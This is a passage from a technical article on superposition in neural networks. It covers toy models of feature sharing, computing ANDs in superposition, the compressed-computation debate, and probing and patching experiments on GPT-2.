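When A and B are both active, with values s and t, the hidden state is s − t, and both reconstructions are too low by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, so with equal importance the loss from sharing is p²/3. If the network drops B instead, it does best by always outputting B's average value, and the loss is p/3 − p²/4. Sharing is better when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. At p = 10%, sharing reduces the loss from 0.031 to 0.003.

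Features arranged in a pentagon are harder to recover than features in an opposite pair, because neighbouring directions overlap positively and the ReLU can remove that overlap only if a negative constant is added first. The trained networks had slightly negative constants, and their feature vectors were slightly longer than 1, which made up for the signal lost to the constants.

### Sharp changes between arrangements

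Whether features share a dimension depends on their importance as well as their sparsity. If B is a tenth as important as A in the two-feature example, the same calculation favors sharing only when p is below 16%. Above that, the errors B causes in A's reading outweigh the benefit of representing B.

Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes by varying the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and p from 100% to 1%. They trained ten networks at each setting, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others. In one region of the map the network dropped the second feature, in another it gave that feature the dimension to itself, and in the third the two features shared the dimension. The boundaries between regions were mostly sharp, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. Each arrangement has its own loss curve, and where two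 curves cross, the best arrangement switches abruptly even though the lowest achievable loss changes continuously.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also started with five equally common features arranged in a pentagon and made one of them rarer. The other four gradually spread into its space. Once the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed to two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions and the rare feature dropped. Training did not find these solutions reliably, so the paper used the lowest-loss result from several runs at each setting.

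In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact loss for two features in one dimension, leaving out the constants b. He found a fourth outcome, in which the network gives both features nearly the same direction, each with length about 0.71, and so confuses them. This may happen when both features are important and often active. McGrath also found that some of the changes between arrangements are smooth, which explains a blurry patch in the original map.

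### How much of a dimension each feature gets

To measure sharing, Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of a feature as

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / (sum over all j of (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²),

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1. If all the directions have length 1, this is 1 divided by 1 plus the feature's squared overlaps with the others. A feature that overlaps with nothing gets a whole dimension. In a triangle, each feature has an overlap of −1/2 with two others, so its share is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

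| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 2/5 |

In a larger experiment, they trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As the features became sparser, the average number of dimensions per stored feature fell, but it stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, where the features formed opposite pairs. The shares of individual features clustered at the values in the table, with some at 3/8, which corresponds to eight features in three dimensions.

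The networks often split the space into perpendicular blocks, and the features in each block form a small shape. For example, five features can occupy three dimensions as a triangle plus an opposite pair. Each feature in the triangle then gets 2/3 of a dimension and each feature in the pair gets 1/2, rather than all five getting 3/5. Features in different blocks don't interfere, which limits how many errors can add up when reading one feature.

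Doubling the number of dimensions, d, doubled the number of stored features. Each feature is active with a fixed probability p, so adding features also adds active ones, whereas the exponential counts of nearly perpendicular directions hold for a fixed number of active features. Elhage and colleagues use a compressed-sensing bound to argue that the number of features can then be at most of order d/(p log(1/p)), which is proportional to d.

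In "Toy Models of Superposition", Elhage and colleagues wrote that the geometry seems "too elegant to be true" and is probably at least partly peculiar to the toy model. They were similarly unsure about what they saw during training, when features jumped from one share of a dimension to another as the loss suddenly dropped. They expected superposition itself and the mixture of polysemantic and single-meaning neurons to carry over to real networks. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently replicated the basic results, so the doubt is mainly about whether they apply to other networks.

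### When sharing is the best use of the space

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) assigns each feature a capacity between 0 and 1. The capacities add up to at most d, the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues show that capacity is the same quantity as dimensionality Dᵢ.

Suppose two features each have part of a dimension. If a little more capacity would reduce the loss more for one than for the other, moving capacity to that feature lowers the total loss. At the best allocation, a little more capacity must therefore reduce the loss equally for every feature with a partial share. This balance is stable only if each further bit of capacity helps less than the last. If each further bit helps more, the best allocation gives every feature either a full dimension or nothing. The argument assumes that extra capacity never hurts and that,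 for every allocation, some matrix W achieves it.

To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues study a network that computes something instead of rebuilding its input. The target is a single number, v₁x₁² + … + vₘxₘ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The network has only d neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the features, and it adds up the results. With the best constant, the average squared error is

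(κ − 1) × sum of (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 × sum over pairs i ≠ j of (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

The first sum measures errors in the terms that belong in the answer. The second measures false terms such as x₁x₂, which appear when directions overlap. The number κ is the kurtosis, here the average of xᵢ⁴. It is 3 for a normal distribution and large for heavy-tailed features, which are usually near zero but occasionally far from it.

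The threshold for sharing is κ = 3. At that value, both sums have a weight of 2, so the loss is lowest when the network matches a diagonal table of importances as closely as d dimensions allow. Keeping the d most important features and dropping the others is one optimal solution. Below 3, sharing is never optimal. Above 3, errors in the true terms are weighted more heavily than false terms, so it is worth accepting some overlap to include more features.

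Above the threshold, importance determines each feature's share. A feature with importance above a cutoff λ gets its own dimension, one below 2λ/(κ − 1) gets nothing, and one in between shares. The cutoff is set so that the capacities add up to d. For example, a network might have three dimensions for six features, five of them with importance 1. If each feature is active 10% of the time, with values spread evenly around zero, the kurtosis κ is 18. The sixth feature then gets its own dimension if its importance is at least 2.1, and the network drops it if its importance is below 0.18. At a kurtosis of 3, both limits would be 1, and the feature would go straight from nothing to a full dimension as its importance passed 1.

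Kurtosis is related to sparsity but also depends on how a feature's active values are distributed. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly around zero, its kurtosis is 1.8/p, so sharing dimensions helps when features are active less than 60% of the time. If the active values are only −1 and 1, kurtosis is 1/p and the limit falls to 33%. Features with a two-sided exponential distribution are never exactly zero, but their kurtosis is 6, so they would share dimensions too. These limits depend on the quadratic model and on features that average zero, so they don't apply directly to features that are simply present or absent.

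The quadratic model's predicted arrangement also differs from the original toy model's. All the features that share dimensions form one large block, with no triangles or pentagons, and a feature's capacity rises steadily with its importance instead of sticking at 1/2. Scherlis and colleagues compared the two setups with several activation functions. In both, very unimportant features got no capacity and sparse features of intermediate importance shared dimensions. But with six features in three dimensions, only the original model kept a feature in a shared dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others.

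### Polysemantic neurons without scarcity

The hidden state of the original toy model has no special axes, so it has no neurons in the usual sense. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, using ten features and five neurons. When features were active at least half the time, every neuron represented one feature. When they were active at most 4% of the time, a different pair of neurons represented each feature. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so all ten features fit, and every neuron was polysemantic.

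They reported the best of 1,000 training runs for each setting. This helps identify which arrangement has the lowest loss, but a real network usually comes from a single run, and its random starting weights may have lasting effects. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, show that random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

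Their model resembles the original one, except that it has at least as many neurons as features and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. At the start, each feature has small random weights to all the neurons. Training strengthens large weights faster than small ones, while the penalty reduces them all by the same amount. Each feature's largest weight therefore tends to grow while its others shrink to zero, leaving the feature with one neuron.

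In a layer of d neurons, two features have a 1/d chance of starting with their largest weights on the same neuron. In half of these cases the weights have opposite signs, so the ReLU can separate the features and nothing pushes them apart. With m features there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so we should expect about m²/(4d) shared neurons. For 256 features, that is 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and about four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range agreed well with the formula. Lecomte and colleagues also found that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect.

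Each input to these networks contained only one feature, so an opposite pair never caused an error. If the features sometimes occurred together, training could reduce error by separating them, and there might be fewer shared neurons. Unrelated features in real data occur together, though perhaps too rarely to have this effect.

The finding makes overlapping directions, as well as polysemantic neurons, weaker evidence that a model is short of dimensions. The two features on a shared neuron have exactly opposite directions, so they are in superposition by the criterion of Elhage and colleagues, even though most of the neurons may be unused. The finding also complicates one of their suggestions. They removed superposition from their toy models by penalising the absolute size of the hidden activations, although this raised the loss. In the model of Lecomte and colleagues, a penalty of this kind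 concentrates each feature on a single neuron, and some features end up on the same one.

### From toy models to language models

Language models differ from these networks in data, training objective and size. Later work has changed some of these conditions and tested which of the 2022 conclusions still hold.

How features share dimensions depends heavily on whether they occur independently. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 features with correlations like those between months, where neighbours tend to occur together. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network did. With six to ten, it used the opposite pairs also seen with independent features. In the narrower spaces, overlap between related features helps the network reconstruct them, and even a linear network benefits from sharing dimensions. Elhage and colleagues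 had seen part of this in 2022. Their networks gave correlated features perpendicular directions when possible, placed them side by side when not, and merged them when dimensions were very scarce.

Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, makes the difference larger. Storing every feature at full length and filtering out the interference requires a total squared length of about m, while using the correlations requires only about d. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, these totals are about 10,000 and 1,000. Consistent with this, Prieto and colleagues found that networks relied more on correlations when trained with weight decay. The original toy model had no such penalty, so it probably keeps related features further apart than a language model would.

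The small shapes, such as triangles and pentagons, seem to depend most on the details of the model. They disappear in the quadratic model. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also cite a theoretical analysis by Cowsik and colleagues of much larger networks with separate matrices for writing and reading. In the limit of large size, every feature affects its own reading by the same amount, and its effects on the other readings are small and average zero. This arrangement is closer to random directions than to the small shapes.

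The slightly negative constants have better support. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study neurons that only have to identify the active features. In their proof, they use the same negative constant for every feature if the directions balance one another, much as in the trained networks. They did no training, so the proof shows that such an arrangement works under a different goal, not that training would find it.

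Next-token prediction is a bigger change. Every network described here reconstructs features that the researchers specified, or computes with them, and its loss includes a weight for each one. A language model has no output or loss term for a feature such as "French", so an error in that feature matters only if it changes the predicted probabilities of the next token. The feature's importance therefore varies with the text and with what later layers do. The budget argument of Scherlis and colleagues could still apply, since it doesn't depend on a particular loss. But someone would have to show that returns diminish in a language model, and the threshold of 3 comes only from the quadratic model.

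Elhage and colleagues compared their predictions with earlier observations of real networks. In the image classifier InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons increases with depth. They suggest that later layers detect rarer things, and that rarer features share dimensions more. This fits the toy model, but the accidental collisions that Lecomte and colleagues describe would also become more common if later layers had more features per neuron. To make sharper predictions, we would need to know how important and how sparse a real model's features are. Elhage and colleagues list this as an open question. They suggest training models of different sizes and inferring the answer from the models' losses and how often their neurons are active.

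## How a layer computes with the features it reads

A layer may be able to read "French" and "question" from the residual stream and still lack the feature "French question". That feature is the AND of the other two: its value is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. No linear readout can supply it. For any linear readout g, with or without an added constant,

g(both) − g(French only) − g(question only) + g(neither) = 0,

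while the same sum for the AND is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The errors in the four readings have to make up the difference, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more.

Computing an AND accurately therefore requires a non-linear step, and a layer has a limited number of neurons to perform it. A million stored features form about 500 billion pairs. A few thousand dimensions can hold the features, but we can't infer from this how many of their ANDs a few thousand neurons can compute.

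The layer also has to read its inputs with some accuracy. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the hidden state is a point in a square. Feature A is present when the first coordinate is positive, and feature B when the second is. A threshold at 0 reads each feature correctly, but points with A and points without it can lie arbitrarily close together. An MLP layer can enlarge small differences only by a limited factor, so it can't return values near 1 on one side of the boundary and near 0 on the other. Three ReLUs can still compute the smaller of the two coordinates, which is positive exactly when both features are present, so the paper's stronger claim, that no MLP layer makes the AND separable by any threshold, seems to be wrong. But Hänni and colleagues are right that the layer can't compute the AND accurately,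 and they require every reading to be within ε of the feature's value, a condition that Garg and colleagues call linear accessibility.

### All pairs from shared neurons

One neuron can compute the AND of two features, A and B, that are each 0 or 1. It adds A and B, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so its output is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Computing the AND of every pair of m features with a separate neuron for each pair takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons.

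Hänni and colleagues instead use each neuron for many pairs of features. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, giving each connection a weight of 1 and the neuron a bias of −1. The neuron outputs 0 if at most one of its features is active, 1 if two are active, and 2 if three are. To read the AND of A and B, they average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

We can do a small example by hand if we choose the subsets carefully instead of at random. Put eight features on the corners of a cube. Use one neuron for each of the six faces, one for each of the six rectangles that join diagonally opposite edges, and one for each of the two tetrahedra formed by alternate corners. This makes 14 neurons with four features each, and every pair of features shares exactly three neurons. With suitable numbering, features 1 and 2 share the neurons {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5,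 6} and {1, 2, 7, 8}. The average of these three is the reading for "1 AND 2":

| Active features | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 2, 5, 6} | {1, 2, 7, 8} | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3, 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When at most three features are active, the reading is at least 1 if features 1 and 2 are both present and at most 0.67 otherwise, so a threshold of 0.8 always separates the two cases. The same holds for every other pair, so 14 neurons compute 28 ANDs. The method fails in the last row, where four features are active, because features 3, 5 and 7 each set off one of the neurons even though feature 2 is absent.

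In the random version, each neuron connects to each feature with probability p, so a pair of features shares about dp² of the d neurons. If A is active and B is not, the other k − 1 active features add about (k − 1)p to the reading. This has to be small, so p must be well below 1/k. But dp² must be well above 1, or there would be too few shared neurons to average over. Both conditions can hold only if d is well above k².

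Hänni and colleagues choose p so that each pair shares about (log m)⁴ neurons. They prove that for a fixed k, a width of order (log m)⁸/ε² is enough to read every pairwise AND to within ε, on every input with at most k active features. For large enough m, this is far fewer neurons than features. But the eighth power makes the result hard to apply at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million features, (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion, which is only about 20 times smaller than the number of pairs.

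### Inputs that already share dimensions

So far each feature has had its own input coordinate. In the residual stream, a neuron that connects to feature i reads it along that feature's readout direction. A neuron that connects to many features adds up the interference from all of them.

Published figures for the width this requires differ. For m features, the abstract of Hänni and colleagues' paper gives m²ᐟ³, ignoring logarithmic factors, while their theorem on this case gives √m/ε². Shi and colleagues quote the theorem and give the exponent 2/3 only for deep circuits. For a million features, m²ᐟ³ is about 10,000 neurons and √m is about 1,000, before including the logarithmic factors and 1/ε².

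A rough estimate supports the abstract's figure, at least for this construction. A neuron connects to about pm features. Each of the k active features disturbs each of those readings by about 1/√d, with a random sign, so the total noise in the neuron is about √(kpm/d). This noise has to stay below 1, or neurons will fire when they shouldn't. Since p is about 1/√d, ignoring logarithms, the number of features m can be at most about d³ᐟ² for a fixed k, so the layer needs a width of about m²ᐟ³. The theorem's proof sketch refers to careful error tracking that leads to √m, but doesn't show it. Another result in the same paper, for random weights, allows m to be any fixed power of d, so neither exponent is a limit on what one layer can do.

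### Keeping errors from building up

Readings of the ANDs that such a layer computes contain small errors. If another layer takes these ANDs as inputs, each of its neurons adds up many readings and their errors. Hänni and colleagues warn that the error may grow exponentially with the number of layers. A network can remove the error along the way, because a binary feature's true value can only be 0 or 1.

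An error-correction layer can reduce noise in the features. Each feature is assigned a random set of about √(d/k) neurons, each with a random sign. The layer reads the features from the noisy state and adds +1 or −1 to every neuron in the active features' sets. Each neuron's total would be a whole number without noise, so the layer can remove small errors by rounding. It does this with a staircase function, made of several ReLUs, that rounds each total to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. For example, 1.2 and 0.9 both become 1.

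Rounding gives the wrong result if the noise in a neuron is larger than 1/3, or if the true total exceeds 2 because three or more active features share the neuron. A few errors from shared neurons do little harm, since each feature is read by averaging over its whole set of neurons. Noise limits the number of features. Each neuron adds up the reading errors of about m/√(kd) features, and if each error is about 1/√d, the total stays small only when m is below about d³ᐟ², as in the estimate above.

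Hänni and colleagues alternate AND layers with correction layers to build a network that emulates a deep logic circuit. If the circuit has m features at each step, with at most k of them active, the network is about m²ᐟ³k² wide and has twice as many layers as the circuit. It works on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues describe the argument as a proof sketch with draft supporting material, so the exact exponents may change.

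### Computing needs more width than storing

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that computing features requires much more width than storing them. If the number of active features is fixed, a width proportional to log m′ is enough to store m′ binary features. To compute m′ features, a network needs a width of at least order √(m′ log m′).

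This lower bound applies to families of tasks, where a single architecture must be able to perform every task in the family by changing only its weights. One family consists of all ordered lists of m′ pairwise ANDs. For example, one task might require "A AND C" as the first output, "B AND F" as the second, and so on. Another family consists of all the ways to rearrange the inputs.

The proof for networks that make no errors is a counting argument. Different tasks need different weights, so the weights must contain enough bits to distinguish all the tasks. Any set of m′ ANDs can be put in m′! orders, so almost every task needs at least about log₂(m′!) bits, which is of order m′ log m′. If each weight has a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of square matrices, its width must be at least of order √(m′ log m′).

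For an example network with one square matrix of 8-bit weights, the table compares the width needed by this count with the width that is enough for storage. The storage width is 4k² ln(m)/ε², with two active features (k = 2) and a tolerance of ε = 0.5.

| Features | Enough to store them | Needed to compute them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 900 | 1,500 |
| 1 trillion | 1,800 | 2.2 million |

The resources needed to store features grow only with the logarithm of the number of features, while those needed to compute with them grow roughly with its square root. The gap is small at a million features but widens as the number increases.

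The bound still holds, up to a constant, for a network that makes errors on a fixed fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. Shi and colleagues note that this is a fraction of the inputs on which one of the required ANDs is true. Otherwise a network that always answered 0 could be right most of the time.

The bound applies to arbitrary lists of ANDs and doesn't limit any single task. It is therefore consistent with the all-pairs construction, which always computes the same list and so can use far fewer neurons. The width in that construction also leaves out the information in the readouts, which distinguish one AND from another. A language model also computes one particular set of features, so the bound is relevant to it only if what it has to learn is about as varied as an arbitrary list of ANDs. If so, a layer of width d can compute at most about d² features. For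 d = 4,096 that is roughly 17 million, compared with the 6 × 10¹⁷ nearly perpendicular directions that fit at a tolerance of 0.2.

Adler and Shavit also construct networks that nearly reach the bound, with a width of order √m′ log m′ and a fixed number of layers. In the all-pairs construction, each input has its own random set of neurons, and the AND of two inputs is available in the neurons their sets share. Adler and Shavit instead give most outputs their own set of neurons, called an output channel, and send both inputs of the AND there. This works well for inputs that few outputs use. An input used by many outputs would interfere with too many channels, so they handle such inputs separately, partly with a method closer to the all-pairs one.

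Their network makes no errors on inputs with at most two active features, so they can stack copies of it to any depth for such inputs. Extending this guarantee to k active features increases the width by a further factor of about k2ᵏ log m, and k2ᵏ alone is about 21 million for k = 20.

### Small networks inside a large one

Logic gates are a narrow kind of computation. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) continues work by Bushnaq and Mendel that replaces the gates with small neural networks. A large network contains many small ones, each performing its own task, and only a few of them are active on a given input.

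In the original construction, each small network stores its hidden state in its own random subspace of the large network's residual stream. Many randomly chosen neurons in the large network compute the output of each small-network neuron, and the large network averages their results. These groups of neurons overlap, so a neuron sometimes receives signals from two active tasks at once and gives a wrong output. If few tasks are active, most neurons in each group are still correct and the average barely changes. The subspaces also overlap, so part of an active task's signal enters the inputs of other tasks.

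Suppose each small network has 10 dimensions and 40 neurons per layer, and the large one has 4,000 dimensions and 16,000 neurons per layer. If the small networks don't share neurons, 400 of them fit. But the construction allows their number to grow in proportion to the number of weights, and the large network has 160,000 times as many weights per layer as a small one. Up to 160,000 small networks might therefore fit, reduced by logarithmic factors and by the number of tasks active at once. Beyond that, the large network would not have enough weights to specify what each small network does, a limit similar to the one in Adler and Shavit's counting argument.

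In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq show that the original error calculation was wrong for networks with several layers, where the errors grow out of control, and present a corrected construction. They find that the main source of error is active circuits leaking into inactive ones, which should do nothing.

This kind of construction requires only that few tasks are active at once. A small network may represent things in any way inside its own subspace, including ways that don't split into one-dimensional features. Computation in superposition therefore doesn't depend on every feature being one-dimensional.

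### What small trained networks learn

Constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Elhage and colleagues gave an early trained example in the toy-models paper. Their network had to output the absolute value of each input feature, which takes two neurons per feature without sharing, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When the features were sparse and outnumbered the neurons, the trained network shared neurons between features. Shi and colleagues describe one trick it used. A feature wrongly raises an unrelated output through one neuron but lowers it by more through another, and the final ReLU sets the negative result to zero.

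Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks on logical formulas such as "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)" and looked for output channels, which are groups of neurons that receive positive weights from both inputs of an AND. They sorted the weights into positive, negative and zero, and found such groups far more often than chance would predict. With longer formulas, accuracy broke down as the network ran out of room for the groups, and it didn't seem to have another method.

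*Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* reports that a network trained to compute all pairwise ANDs learned a dense solution, in which every neuron contributes to every output, instead of the sparse connections used in the theoretical constructions.

### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

Researchers have argued longer about one small model. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. If it computed 50 of these perfectly and ignored the other 50, its average squared error would be 0.083 per active feature. The trained network's error was lower, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons.

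Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The original network stores its 100 inputs along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. It reads its outputs along the same directions, which overlap slightly, so each output also picks up a little of the other inputs. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the neurons are in effect trained on the target

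ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M contains the corrections needed to cancel this leakage. The network can reduce its loss by fitting Mx without computing any more ReLU functions.

They tested this by changing M directly. When they set it to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline of 50 perfect functions. A network first trained with M also fell back to the baseline as soon as training continued without M, so M does more than help training find a good solution. Larger random mixing terms gave lower losses, up to a typical entry size of about 0.03. Bhagat and colleagues also built weights by hand from M alone, which beat the baseline but didn't match the trained network. They therefore identified the source of the advantage, but not the full mechanism. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single training runs.

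In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing term and changed the loss instead. With squared error, the network still learned only half of the 100 functions. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error, it learned all of them about equally well.

A made-up example shows why the exponent matters. Suppose that ignoring a feature causes one error of 0.6, while sharing neurons causes 40 errors of 0.1 because the feature leaks into other outputs. The squared errors sum to 0.36 for ignoring the feature and 0.40 for sharing, so ignoring is slightly better. The fourth powers sum to 0.13 for ignoring and 0.004 for sharing, so sharing is much better. Consistent with this, every exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, from 2.5 to 8, led to shared neurons.

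In the resulting network, each feature has strong positive weights, about 0.34, to five to seven of the 50 neurons and weights close to zero to the others. Each neuron has strong weights from 10 to 12 features. The output weights nearly invert the input weights, so each feature's output comes mainly from its own neurons. To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations that one feature produced to another feature's neurons. For every pair they tried, the strongest output was then the second feature's. The outputs are only about 81% as large as they should be, because shrinking them reduces the leakage into inactive features.

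A list of which neurons belong to which feature, together with three numbers, describes the network well. The numbers are a weight for the feature's own neurons, a weight for the others and a scale for the output. A network built this way has 1.13 times the loss of the trained one, while the baseline of 50 perfect functions has about 28 times. Hand-designed lists do about as well, but none beats the trained network, so a small part of its performance remains unexplained.

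This is good evidence that training can produce a shared code for computation, at least in one small layer. Language models are trained on neither squared errors nor their fourth powers, so we can't infer from this experiment which kind of solution they learn. The task is also easier than computing an AND in one respect, because each output depends on a single input rather than a combination of features.

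### ANDs that nobody trained

Even if a trained layer makes an AND readable, the model may not have learned to compute it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with random weights and no constants makes all pairwise ANDs readable if it has enough neurons, again on the order of 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors.

To read "A AND B", sort the neurons by whether their weights from A and B have the same sign or opposite signs, and subtract the second group's average output from the first's. If the weights follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and no other features are active, the averages are:

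| Active features | Same-sign neurons | Opposite-sign neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

When only A is active, B's weights have no effect, so the two averages are equal. When both are active, their contributions reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second. Dividing the difference between the averages by 0.47 gives A AND B. Other active features add noise, but the averages become more precise as the number of neurons grows.

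The same applies to the exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two features is present, because

A XOR B = A + B − 2 × (A AND B).

If A, B and their AND are all readable, so is their XOR. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why linear probes can find the XOR of seemingly arbitrary pairs of features in language models, including pairs that the model would have little reason to combine. Marks (2024) discusses this observation in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. He points out that the number of possible XORs grows exponentially with the number of features if an XOR can combine any number of them, so a model could hardly set aside space for each. One explanation he considers is that XORs are readable "by accident", as a by-product of other computations.

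Even a very accurate probe for an AND or an XOR is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that feature. Hänni and colleagues give the same warning about sparse autoencoders, which may also find features that play no part in the model's later computation. A useful control is to train the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights. If the probe succeeds there too, its success on the trained model is little evidence of what training added. If it fails there, training has made the feature easier to read, but researchers still have to change the feature's value and check whether later layers respond.

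## What has been found in trained language models

Researchers choose the features in a toy network, but in a trained language model they have to find them, and each method of finding them tests only some of the hypothesis's claims. Linear probes test whether a dot product recovers a feature's value, and interventions test whether the model uses the feature's direction. The main evidence that features outnumber dimensions comes from sparse autoencoders, and it is weaker than it first appears.

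### Reading a binary feature

To fit a linear probe, researchers run a model on labelled examples, some with the feature and some without, and record the hidden state h at one layer. They then use logistic regression to look for a vector r and a constant b such that r · h + b is positive for examples with the feature and negative for the others. The probe's accuracy on new examples measures how well a single direction separates the two groups.

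Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, fitted such probes to 175 categories of words, such as animals, emotions and professions, in the small language model Qwen 3.5-4B. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a random word from the category scores higher than a random word from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. The average AUC was 0.996 with 100 training examples per category and 0.999 with 4,000. A non-linear network with 128 hidden neurons did slightly worse at every training size, so one dot product was enough for these features. The test is easy, though, because a word's embedding already shows whether it names an animal, for example, before the first layer processes it.

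A harder case is a feature that depends on the whole sentence. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small predicts this word. Some attention heads (the units that make up the attention part of a layer) in layers 7 and 8 write a signal into the residual stream. The signal depends on whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Heads in later layers use the signal to attend to the other name and copy it.

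Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, asked whether this binary feature has a single direction in the stream. They calculated which direction most strongly shifts the later heads' attention from one name to the other, and also searched for the direction that changes the model's answer most when altered. The two directions had a cosine of 0.78, compared with about 0.04 for a typical pair of random directions in 768 dimensions. Both also separated the two kinds of sentence well. The attention calculation starts from what later layers read, so the agreement supports the claim that they read this feature along a direction.

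### Changing the value

To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the hidden state along it and let the remaining layers run. They can add a multiple of the direction, clamp the feature's value to a chosen number, or copy the value from another text, which is called patching. For a direction v of length 1, patching from text A into text B replaces B's hidden state with

h(B) + (v · h(A) − v · h(B)) v.

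The new state has A's value along v and B's values in every perpendicular direction.

In the sentences about Mary and John, GPT-2 small favors the right name by odds of about 33 to 1. Makelov and colleagues patched in the value from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, which should make the model choose the wrong one. They measured the percentage drop in the log odds of the right name over the wrong one. At 100%, the model favors neither name on average, and above 100% it favors the wrong one.

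Replacing the entire hidden state at the last token gave 124%. Replacing only its component along the single direction found by search gave 141%, and the model then chose the wrong name in 75% of cases. The single direction probably did better than the full replacement because it was optimised for this effect. The direction from the attention calculation, which was not optimised in this way, gave 112%. These results are good evidence that one binary feature has one direction, but they don't show how many other features share the space.

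### Dormant pathways

The same search also found a direction among the MLP neurons of layer 8, and patching along it removed 47% of the preference for the right name. But patching all 3,072 neurons of that MLP slightly increased that preference. One direction could apparently change the answer even though the MLP as a whole contributes almost nothing to it.

Makelov and colleagues explain this with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, which equals x. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 has a connection to the output but is always 0, so only unit 3 carries the information. Now take an input of 1 and patch in the value for an input of 5 along (0.71, 0.71, 0), halfway between the first two axes. The hidden state changes from

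(1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1),

and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. Yet unit 3 still has the value 1. The difference between the two inputs came from unit 1, and the patch moved half of it into unit 2, which is normally dormant.

MLP layers allow many such combinations. The 3,072 neurons write to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the stream. Makelov and colleagues found a direction that changed the answer even after they replaced the layer's weights with random ones. They also found misleading directions that make the larger GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Changing a model's factual answer by patching an MLP is therefore weak evidence that the MLP stored the fact.

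One check is to remove the part of the direction that has no connection to the output and patch again. This reduced the MLP direction's effect from 47% to 14%. Removing the part of the residual-stream direction that the name-copying heads cannot read reduced its effect only from 141% to 128%. The residual stream is less prone to this illusion because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position passes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch.

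### Searching without labels

Probes and patches usually start with a feature that somebody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder starts with a large collection of hidden states and no labels. Its encoder computes m values from each hidden state h,

zᵢ = ReLU(rᵢ · h + bᵢ),

and its decoder tries to rebuild the state from them:

h′ = z₁v₁ + … + zₘvₘ + a constant vector.

If the directions vᵢ have length 1, training reduces

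|h − h′|² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ).

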